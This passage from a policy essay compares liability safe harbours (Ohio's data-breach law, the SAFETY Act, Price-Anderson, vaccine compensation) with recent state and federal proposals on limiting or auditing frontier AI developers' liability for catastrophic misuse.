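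The other case concerned CBIZ, a company that administers employee benefits. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the negligence claim continue. An affirmative defence rarely ends a lawsuit that early, because the defendant has to prove facts while the judge still assumes the plaintiffs' version is true. So the defence saves a company much less in legal fees than the legislature hoped.

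The lack of rulings on the defence has several possible explanations. The law may have deterred suits, plaintiffs may have filed elsewhere, companies may have raised the defence and settled before any ruling, or few companies may have qualified for it.

The best available figures on who uses a framework come from Ohio's neighbour Indiana, where a proposed safe harbour had failed. For *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity*, Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) emailed a survey to more than 3,000 organisations there and got 197 complete responses, a rate of about 6%. About 30% of respondents used an outside framework to make security decisions, and 59% of those used NIST's, or roughly 18% of all respondents. Another 34% weren't sure whether they used one. Among organisations with more than 50 employees, 48% used a framework, compared with 17% of smaller ones.

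The true shares are probably lower, since large organisations were overrepresented and people who answer a survey about cybersecurity tend to care about it. Shackelford and his co-authors call their results exploratory and say there is little data on whether organisations adopt the practices that state laws reward. They did not survey organisations in Ohio. Even if they had surveyed 197 there too, the margin of error on the difference between the two states would have been nearly 8 percentage points, so they could have missed a large effect.

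Breach counts alone also can't show whether Ohio's law worked. Quinn Emanuel cites figures showing that reported incidents nationwide rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024. Ohio companies would have suffered more breaches over that period even if the law had worked well, so a study would have to compare them with similar companies elsewhere.

Researchers have measured the effects of a different set of laws, those that require companies to disclose data breaches. Kesari (2024) used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000 to compare each state that passed a law with a weighted average of states that had not yet done so. Requiring companies to notify state regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10%, while basic disclosure duties and private rights to sue had only small effects. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports. The 10% figure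 is uncertain because other research has found that notification laws reduced neither breaches nor the later misuse of data.

If, as Kesari's result suggests, the threat of a private lawsuit does little to change how companies protect data, then the promise of fewer suits probably does little too. Ohio would also have lost little deterrence by making that promise. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) contrasts Ohio's law with California's, which gave consumers a new right to sue over poor security that same summer. Comparing the two states was a possible way to test whether the threat of lawsuits changes what companies do.

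Whether or not Ohio's law improved security, people whose data hackers steal from a company that followed a framework can't recover from the company in tort, and the hackers are usually out of reach. Victims of catastrophic AI misuse would be in a similar position. But the effect of a safe harbour should have been much easier to measure in Ohio, where thousands of businesses could have adopted a framework and breaches happen every week. If nobody measured an effect there in seven years, nobody is likely to measure one from a safe harbour for five frontier developers. A legislature would have to write data collection into the law, for instance by making adopters report what they changed in order to qualify.

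Adoption figures could also mislead. NTIA quotes a warning from the Future Society, a policy group, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits mainly to escape liability. A rise in certificates after a safe harbour passed could reflect liability-washing as well as better security.

### Protection for anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, sellers of screening equipment and security services feared that a single failure could bankrupt them. In 2002 Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (SAFETY Act) to stop such fears from keeping useful technology off the market (Mondaq, *The SAFETY Act*). Ruinous lawsuits against a company over a mass killing committed by someone else are also the problem at the centre of the AI debate. In its final rules, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) called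 the Act a critical tool for expanding the "creation, proliferation and use" of anti-terrorism technology.

A seller applies to the department, which examines the particular product or service. Among other things, officials consider whether it works, whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable risk of lawsuits, and whether the seller would be likely to withhold it from the market without protection. None of the AI proposals discussed so far includes the last criterion, which is meant to avoid giving up victims' claims in return for something the company would have done anyway.

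Approval comes at two levels. The first, Designation, caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance the department sets. Victims can sue only in federal court and can't get punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends*. The department can't demand more insurance than sellers can reasonably buy, or so much that it would distort the product's price.

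For the second level, Certification, the department reviews the technology more closely and must find that it will perform as intended and is safe to use. Certification adds the near-complete defence described earlier.

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case had this kind of protection and was required to carry $150 million of insurance. Under Designation, the families could collect up to $150 million of their $600 million loss. That is the same limit as under a $150 million liability cap, but insurance would cover the payment. Under Certification, they would probably get nothing unless the developer had lied to the department about its safeguards.

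The department also issues Block Designations, which come closest to a standards-based safe harbour. It approves a whole category of technology that meets set performance standards, and each seller in the category then gets a faster review with little technical paperwork (Department of Homeland Security, *Block Designations*). A designation from August 2024 covers dog teams that sniff air cargo for explosives. Block designation suits dog teams well because an examiner can hide explosives in a cargo shed and count how many the dog finds, and the dogs change little from year to year. An AI model's safeguards against disguised requests are harder to test and change far more often.

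### Many approvals, no verdict

Sellers were slow to apply for SAFETY Act protection. Officials had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 the department had received 19 full ones and approved none. Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004) reports that three congressional committee chairmen complained about the bureaucracy. According to Rusling's *SAFETY Act participation grows*, the department hadn't had enough staff to run the programme, and applications surged only about six years after the Act passed. CAISI could easily face the same staff shortage and slow uptake.

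SecurityInfoWatch gives a later total of more than 1,000 approved technologies, and the department was still adding to them in 2026. This is the clearest evidence in any of these schemes that companies will submit to an official review in return for protection from lawsuits. But we can't tell from the number of approvals how many of these technologies exist because of the Act. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* includes, for example, a firm approved in February 2026 whose unarmed guards patrol on foot, watch security cameras and screen visitors. Companies sold guard services long before the Act passed in 2002. Perhaps the firm improved its vetting or training to get through the review, which would be a benefit, but nobody has published a measurement of it. The department's *SAFETY Act Metrics* cover the number of applications and how long they take.

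Courts have barely tested the Act. The protection applies only to an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides what counts as one. The closest the Act came to a test was after the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, when a gunman in a hotel owned by MGM Resorts fired on a music festival and killed 58 people that night. The festival's security contractor had a Certification. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 survivors and relatives, asking for a ruling that the Certification protected MGM too, as the contractor's customer. The FBI never established a clear motive, and the Secretary didn't declare the shooting an act of terrorism. Before any judge ruled on the argument, MGM settled with the victims for $800 million, of which insurers paid $751 million.

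The one large dispute under the Act therefore ended roughly as it would have under ordinary liability and insurance. It also shows how a conditional safe harbour can leave a company unsure whether it is protected. MGM couldn't know whether the protection applied until an official had classified the attack, and the statute left room to argue about whom it protected. An AI law could avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the triggering event in terms of deaths or damage instead of the attacker's motive, and by stating whether a developer's certificate also covers the businesses that deploy its model.

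The SAFETY Act resembles the AI proposals in the source of the harm, the size of the possible loss and the use of an official review, but it covers very different products. An explosives detector exists to stop attacks, so the public gains from each additional sale, and Congress was willing to give up some compensation for victims to increase sales. A general-purpose AI model can help an attacker, and developers need little encouragement to sell it. The Act is therefore a better precedent for protecting companies that sell biosecurity screening or misuse detection than for protecting model developers. Its five-year approvals would also be too long for AI models.

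### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to address a problem much like that of frontier AI. A small number of companies had a very small chance of causing a disaster that none of them could pay for. Reactor builders told Congress that they wouldn't go ahead without protection. The Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million, with $60 million from the private insurance then available and $500 million from the government.

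Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry, and the scheme now has two layers. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With some 95 reactors, the two layers add up to

$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16 billion.

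Nuclear operators owe nothing above the liability cap, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for victims. In a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were careful, but victims still have to prove that radiation caused their injuries.

On these terms, the families in the pathogen case would collect the full $600 million. The developer's insurer would pay $500 million, and the operators would together pay the remaining $100 million, or just over $1 million per reactor.

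The largest American test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers were paying evacuated families' living expenses within days. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer, and the second layer has never paid out for any accident. About 2,000 residents sued, blaming the accident for their illnesses, but lost, mainly because they couldn't show that they had received enough radiation.

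A worse accident could easily exceed the cap, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the excess. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone for the Fukushima disaster would come to ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion. Kierans and colleagues make the general point that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that Price-Anderson shows how a cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, and they suggest certifying AI developers on that model. The history doesn't support this very well. The cap helped to persuade companies to build reactors, but their safety standards were never voluntary. An operator needs a federal licence, must obey detailed rules, and can lose the licence for breaking them. Price-Anderson is evidence for combining binding rules with limited liability, but it doesn't show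 what operators would have done if the rules had been optional. Kierans and colleagues are more convincing when they note that, even with the cap, operators stay liable for harm by third parties such as saboteurs if their own security was inadequate.

It is hard to say whether the cap made operators less careful. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. That year the operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants, partly because each had learned that another company's accident could end the industry. The shared second layer also gives them a reason to watch one another. Regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island too, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these causes.

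Japan's experience weakens the case that higher liability would solve the problem. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit, even if it was not at fault. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster nonetheless encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The company couldn't pay for the damage, and the government had to rescue it. Nominally unlimited liability had given its managers little reason to prepare for a loss many times larger than the company could bear.

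A version of the second layer might work for AI. If five frontier developers shared the cost of a $10 billion catastrophe equally, each would pay $2 billion, which the largest could afford. Each would also have a financial reason to object when a rival neglected safety. In the $5 trillion catastrophe, each would owe $1 trillion, and the pool would fail. Membership would have to be compulsory, because a careful developer would gain nothing from insuring a careless one.

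### Childhood vaccines

The 1986 vaccine law went further in separating compensation from blame. In the early 1980s parents sued over the whooping cough vaccine, several manufacturers left the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress created a federal programme that pays for vaccine injuries whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Congress funds it with an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

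A family files a claim with a special court and doesn't have to identify a defect in the vaccine. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family must prove causation. Awards cover medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that families can't sue over a vaccine's design. By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to roughly 12,000 claimants and dismissed a similar number of claims.

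The protection seems to have achieved Congress's main goal, since manufacturers kept making vaccines and developed new ones. Shortages still occurred around 2001, for reasons that had little to do with lawsuits. Vaccines also became safer in some respects. In the 1990s the United States switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, and in 1999 the manufacturer of a new rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after reports of bowel obstructions.

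Liability can't explain much of those changes, because the manufacturers were already largely protected from it. Regulators had to license each vaccine, and the 1986 law required doctors and manufacturers to report injuries, which helped officials spot the rotavirus problem within a year. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, argued that the FDA doesn't require manufacturers to keep improving a licensed design, and that barring lawsuits over design left nobody to make them do it. The record since 1986 doesn't clearly support her concern, but officials examine vaccines before sale and monitor them afterwards, and an AI developer following a voluntary framework faces neither check.

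No-fault compensation is attractive for AI because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, foreseeability or a defect, but they would still have to connect their injuries to a model. An official table of injuries works for vaccines because doctors know when each child received a dose and what reactions to look for. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how attackers use downloaded models.

The amounts would also disappoint many families. At the vaccine programme's rate, the forty deaths in the railway station would lead to payments of $250,000 each, or $10 million in total. Survivors would also be compensated for medical costs and lost earnings.

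The funding of vaccine injury compensation would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Vaccines injure few children, but with millions vaccinated the number of injuries is steady enough for a small tax to cover the claims. Suppose five developers have each adopted the standard, which leaves each with a 0.6% yearly risk of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. A levy equal to the expected damage would raise $300 million a year, so the fund would need about 33 years to reach $10 billion. There would be a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe before then. If one happened at the end of the third year, the fund would hold $900 million, and unless the government lent it the rest, victims would receive only 9% of their losses.

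## What legislatures have offered developers, and what they have withdrawn

Congress protected reactor builders and vaccine makers because it feared they would leave the market. Few people expect AI developers to leave, and legislators have offered them much less. Colorado and Texas have enacted defences that refer to NIST's framework, but neither reduces what a developer owes to the people its model harms. No legislature appears to have passed a defence that does, although California and Illinois both considered one.

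### Defences against the attorney general

Colorado acted first, in 2024, with an AI act meant to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A business that used such a system had to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. As Fryc points out, the act also offered a defence to companies that followed these same frameworks. To use the defence, a company also had to find and correct the violation itself.

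No company ever used the defence. Legislators postponed the act until the end of June 2026, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The working group that proposed the revisions had already removed every mention of outside standards, so the replacement probably omits the defence.

The Texas act passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage people to commit crimes or harm themselves. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It also has a defence if someone else used its system in a way the act forbids.

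Only the state attorney general can sue under the Texas act, as was true of Colorado's. The maximum fine in Texas is $200,000 for a single violation, plus daily fines if the violation continues. The developer in the earlier examples would not spend $15 million a year on a standard to gain a defence against fines of that size, though a company already doing a review might write it down to gain that defence.

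Neither act created or removed a right to sue for injured people. The families in the pathogen case could sue for negligence in both states, and the developer's compliance with NIST's framework would be evidence of care, as it is under the default rule. The older Texas statute that defeated Sarah Milburn's claim against Honda wouldn't help the developer, because it applies to mandatory federal safety standards and NIST's framework is voluntary.

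Other states refer to outside standards without offering protection from lawsuits. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes such standards into account. California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they use such standards. A Washington bill, HB 2157, would go a little further by presuming that a company that follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001 has met the bill's requirements.

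### From a complete defence to a piece of evidence

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. By late March, Senator McNerney had replaced that text with a version of Dean Ball's proposed scheme. The attorney general would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. Certification would provide an affirmative defence even broader than the protection Ball proposed, because it was not limited to misuse by other people and covered businesses that deployed a certified model as well as its developer.

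The bill won little support from the companies that stood to gain from it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support. Plaintiffs' lawyers and child advocates opposed it, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" unclear and kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted California to rely on established organisations such as ISO instead of creating new ones.

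McNerney accepted a rebuttable presumption in place of the defence, and it would protect only developers. The committee approved the bill in that form on April 29, 2025, by 10 votes to none.

By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. The Senate's floor analysis that month describes a bill under which a state commission on AI standards would designate independent verification organisations. The Senate passed it 31 to 7. In June the bill was amended to have the commission write two levels of standards. The lower level would cover compliance with state law, and the higher would identify systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety.

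By the time the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee heard the bill on July 1, the list of opponents no longer included the plaintiffs' lawyers, child advocates or other public interest groups from 2025. TechNet was on the list, and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. The Chamber now doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to write standards for every industry, and asked whether those standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

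Amendments over the summer removed the commission and both levels of standards from the bill. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9. CIO Dive reports that he also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, that day.

The enacted text contains no defence, presumption, cap or immunity. Two clauses deal with lawsuits. Under one, failing to comply with a standard cannot by itself make anyone liable. Under the other, the fact that a company has had an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. McNerney accepted the second clause in July, among other amendments.

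In the pathogen case, the jury would hear about both the audit and the engineer's memo and decide whether the developer had been careless. This is very close to the default rule. The clause might still help a developer slightly in a product liability case, because some courts exclude evidence of compliance with standards in such cases, and the clause would make it harder for a California judge to exclude an audit.

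The law also dropped most of what developers would have had to do in return for protection. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must write criteria for choosing verification organisations, but it doesn't have to write safety standards for AI. Each organisation that applies proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The audits that the law defines cover a company's internal controls and processes, so a company could get an entirely favourable audit without anyone testing whether its model helps users work with dangerous pathogens. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and those that do can choose and pay their own, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

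It isn't clear which standards would make an audit relevant in court. The agency has to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors, and perhaps any of those would count. If so, a developer could pick an undemanding one, but the families' lawyers could tell the jury that it had.

### The Illinois shield

The boldest offer was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. It would have freed frontier developers from liability for what it called critical harms, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful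 human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, thresholds for danger, safeguards and several other things, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer could redact trade secrets. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

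A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to let the agency examine the developer's models, evaluate them for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and release information about the evaluations of public models, but the models did not have to do well. OpenAI had signed the European code in 2025 and had agreed in 2024 to give what is now CAISI access to its models, so it might have qualified without doing anything new. The public would then have given up legal claims without receiving any extra precautions.

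Forty people died in the pathogen case, so the shield would have covered it if at least 60 of the 300 illnesses were serious. The developer's decision to postpone the engineer's fix would not have broken the shield's conditions if the developer made it after releasing the model. The families could have won only by showing that the managers who read the memo were reckless.

Strangely, the threshold would also have removed a careless developer's liability once enough people were harmed. The families' losses in the pathogen case come to $600 million for 340 people, or about $1.8 million each. At that rate, a careless developer whose model helped an attacker kill or seriously injure 99 people would owe about $175 million, but the developer would owe nothing if the attacker killed or seriously injured 100.

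Protection from liability above a threshold can make sense for disasters that no company could pay for anyway, but $1 billion is far too low. The biggest developers could pay several times as much, so the bill would have removed liability for disasters where it still gives them a reason to be careful. Ball had suggested the reverse, protection only below a threshold.

The bill's protection for developers was also oddly selective about misuse. It covered a developer whose model helped a terrorist with a biological weapon, but apparently not one whose model a criminal gang directed through a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, because humans were involved throughout and the attack used none of the listed kinds of weapon.

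### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI testified for SB 3444, and Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". In April an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic came out against the bill the same month. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

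Academics also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil objected that the bill gave developers near-total protection in return for weak requirements. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* quotes a lawyer, Elena Gurevich, who feared that the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals".

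In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved the states towards a common approach to frontier safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval. That is hard to accept at face value, since the shield was the bill's main provision. Developers had to publish the bill's safety documents only if they wanted the protection. The testimony does explain why OpenAI could oppose "blanket safe harbors" in its own proposals a month later.

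OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Among other things, it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) emphasises the bill's annual outside audit, which checks whether a company keeps its own commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The first duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

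Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates no private right to sue over a violation, but its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety duties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

If the pathogen attack happened after these duties began, the families would still sue for negligence, but with more evidence. The developer would have published its framework and a summary of its audit. If the engineer had used the anonymous reporting channel the law requires, directors would have seen her warning within about three months. The families could argue that any failure to follow the framework was a sign of carelessness.

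The Illinois law contains what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a safe harbour, and California and New York have similar provisions. A developer can declare that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. It then counts as complying with the state law as long as it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the state law. In Illinois the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own, and Congress has not yet passed anything that would qualify.

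This is a trade between a developer and a state government, and victims give up nothing. The developer adopts a federal standard, which may be voluntary, and avoids a duplicate set of state duties. This may be the easiest way for CAISI to give its guidance legal force, because three large states have already passed the necessary laws.

### Smaller offers

Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers in a much narrower set of cases. It would cover errors by AI products that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use in their work for clients. The developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the model, along with the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

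The RISE Act's reasoning resembles a rule courts apply to medicines. A drug company usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can judge the risk. Under the Act, a professional who knew a model's limits would take responsibility for relying on it. That makes sense for a mistaken diagnosis, but it does not apply to catastrophic misuse, since the attacker in the pathogen case was not a professional serving a client. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

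Four state bills in Fryc's survey would protect developers from product liability suits in return for testing and a data sheet: SB 3502 and SB 3590 in Illinois, HB 712 in Maryland and H 792 in Vermont. None appears to have become law.

The bills measure compliance mostly against "industry best practices", so a court deciding whether a developer qualified would have to hear experts argue about what best practice was, much as in a negligence trial. The data sheet, which has to cover foreseeable risks, is a better idea. If the engineer in the pathogen case wrote her memo before the filing, the developer would have to report the weakness and explain what it had done about it, or risk losing the protection.

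Some states are exploring verification before deciding what legal effect to give it. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme for verification organisations in 2026, and Virginia is studying the idea. Ohio, which passed the first data breach safe harbour, has a bill on verification organisations, HB 628. TechNet complained to California legislators that these schemes rest on different assumptions and could give developers conflicting definitions of best practice. But a pilot could show how much audits cost and what they find, which nobody recorded for Ohio's data breach law.

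### Why the protection dropped out

The table compares the main offers, including the successive versions of SB 813.

| Measure | What a company must do | What it gets | Claims affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI act, 2024 | Follow NIST, ISO 42001 or an equivalent, and find and fix the violation | Affirmative defence | Attorney general's only | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
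| Texas's AI act, 2025 | Follow NIST or an equivalent, and find the violation through internal review | Defence | Attorney general's only | In force |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Get a private certificate | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct | Injury and property damage | Weakened in April 2025 |
| California SB 813, after April 2025 | Get a private certificate | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Injury and property damage, against developers | Dropped by January 2026 |
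| California SB 813, September 2026 | Have an audit, if it chooses | The audit is relevant evidence | Claims that AI caused harm | Law |
| Federal RISE Act, 2025 | Publish details of the model | Immunity, except for recklessness or worse | Errors in professionals' work for clients | Not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and report, or use the European or federal route | Immunity, except for recklessness or intent | Disasters above the threshold | Legislature passed SB 315 instead |
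| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills, 2026 | Test to industry best practice and file a data sheet | Safe harbour | Product liability | Apparently not passed |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Meet a designated federal standard | Counts as compliance with the state law | State enforcement only | Law; first duties begin in January 2027 |

Interest-group politics is part of the explanation. Plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups knew what they would lose under SB 813, and they fought it. Companies had less to gain because, as the earlier calculations showed, most developers probably face little expected liability for catastrophes. A certificate that removes that liability isn't worth much to them, while the cost of getting certified is certain. The trade associations' opposition fits that account, but there are other possible explanations. The associations also represent thousands of businesses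 that only use AI, and some of their members may have preferred to wait for Congress to override state law altogether.

SB 813 also survived without the presumption because Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, continued to sponsor it. Official recognition could bring verification organisations customers even if it gave those customers no defence in court. The plaintiffs' lawyers had little reason to oppose a bill that left their clients' claims intact.

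Illinois's SB 3444 was very hard to defend in public because it would have granted immunity for mass deaths. Ohio's data breach law protected thousands of local businesses from claims over stolen personal information, whereas the Illinois bill would have protected a handful of very rich companies from claims by people whose relatives had died in a biological attack. OpenAI was by then facing lawsuits over several killings, and it abandoned the liability shield within about a month of the first headlines.

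The Illinois legislature also heard proposals to increase developers' liability. In May, the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged it to pass HB 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm. According to Munis, SB 3261, the bill that became SB 315, would originally have made developers liable when their models harmed children, but the final law omits that provision too. Legislators agreed on audits and reports but not on whether developers should be more or less liable.

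The most important reason may be that Illinois secured independent audits of developers without giving them protection from lawsuits in return. Audit requirements had often failed before. The Assembly committee lists four California bills, including the state's frontier safety law, that dropped independent audits included in earlier versions. New York's frontier bill also lost its audit requirement, which Transformer attributes to industry opposition. In 2026, however, two of the leading developers endorsed compulsory audits without protection from lawsuits, the kind of incentive a legislature might have to offer if developers always resisted audits. In OpenAI's own account, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the resulting law as part of a common national baseline.

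That weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for a safe harbour, though agreeing required little of them. Under SB 315, an auditor checks a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is $1 million, whereas the developer in the earlier example obeyed the standard only when the yearly fine exceeded $14 million. OpenAI and Anthropic might have bargained much harder over a standard that forced them to delay releases or spend hundreds of millions of dollars on security.

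The record is also short, and the two most ambitious bills were in California and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature and plaintiffs' lawyers are influential. Republican legislatures in Texas and Tennessee have limited companies' liability for data breaches in the past three years and might be more receptive to a similar offer for AI.
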